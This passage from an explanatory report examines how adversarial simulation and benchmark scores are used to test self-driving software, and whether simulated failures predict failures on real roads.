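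Variations on a known type can still be useful, because a car may handle a cut-in at 15 metres and fail at 12. Trained attackers can also find sequences that nobody listed, and Sun, Feng and colleagues keep outliers to preserve them. But the reward limits what attackers look for, so traffic trained to cause crashes would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus fault, which led to no known collisions. An ordinary simulated scene could have revealed the fault if it had included a school bus and a check for driving past its stop arm.

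### Whether the scores predict failures on the road

A benchmark is a good substitute for road experience only if systems that do better on it also fail less often on the road. Xu and colleagues checked their score by improving one planner in steps. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the rare scenes, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the planner sampled several answers. So the score responds to changes that should help, but the planner never drove a car. Motional's benchmark replays the surrounding traffic as recorded, so other drivers cannot react to the planned path. Liu and colleagues let their network drive, but only in simulation, and Huang, Ma and Ke leave tests on driving software to future work.

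None of these works compares its scores with failures on public roads. The closest evidence comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), in which Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated cases with a real car on a test track. Just over 60% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, compared with about 7% of those that were safe in simulation. The simulator was clearly informative, but more than a third of the cases it classed as unsafe were safe on the track. The experiment was also small, and it cannot show how many dangers on the road were missing from the simulator.

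A direct test would score several software versions that have already driven millions of miles, then check whether the versions with the worst scores also had the most failures per mile. Only the companies have the data for this test, and Shimanuki and colleagues observe that these companies keep much of their method secret to protect their competitive advantage.
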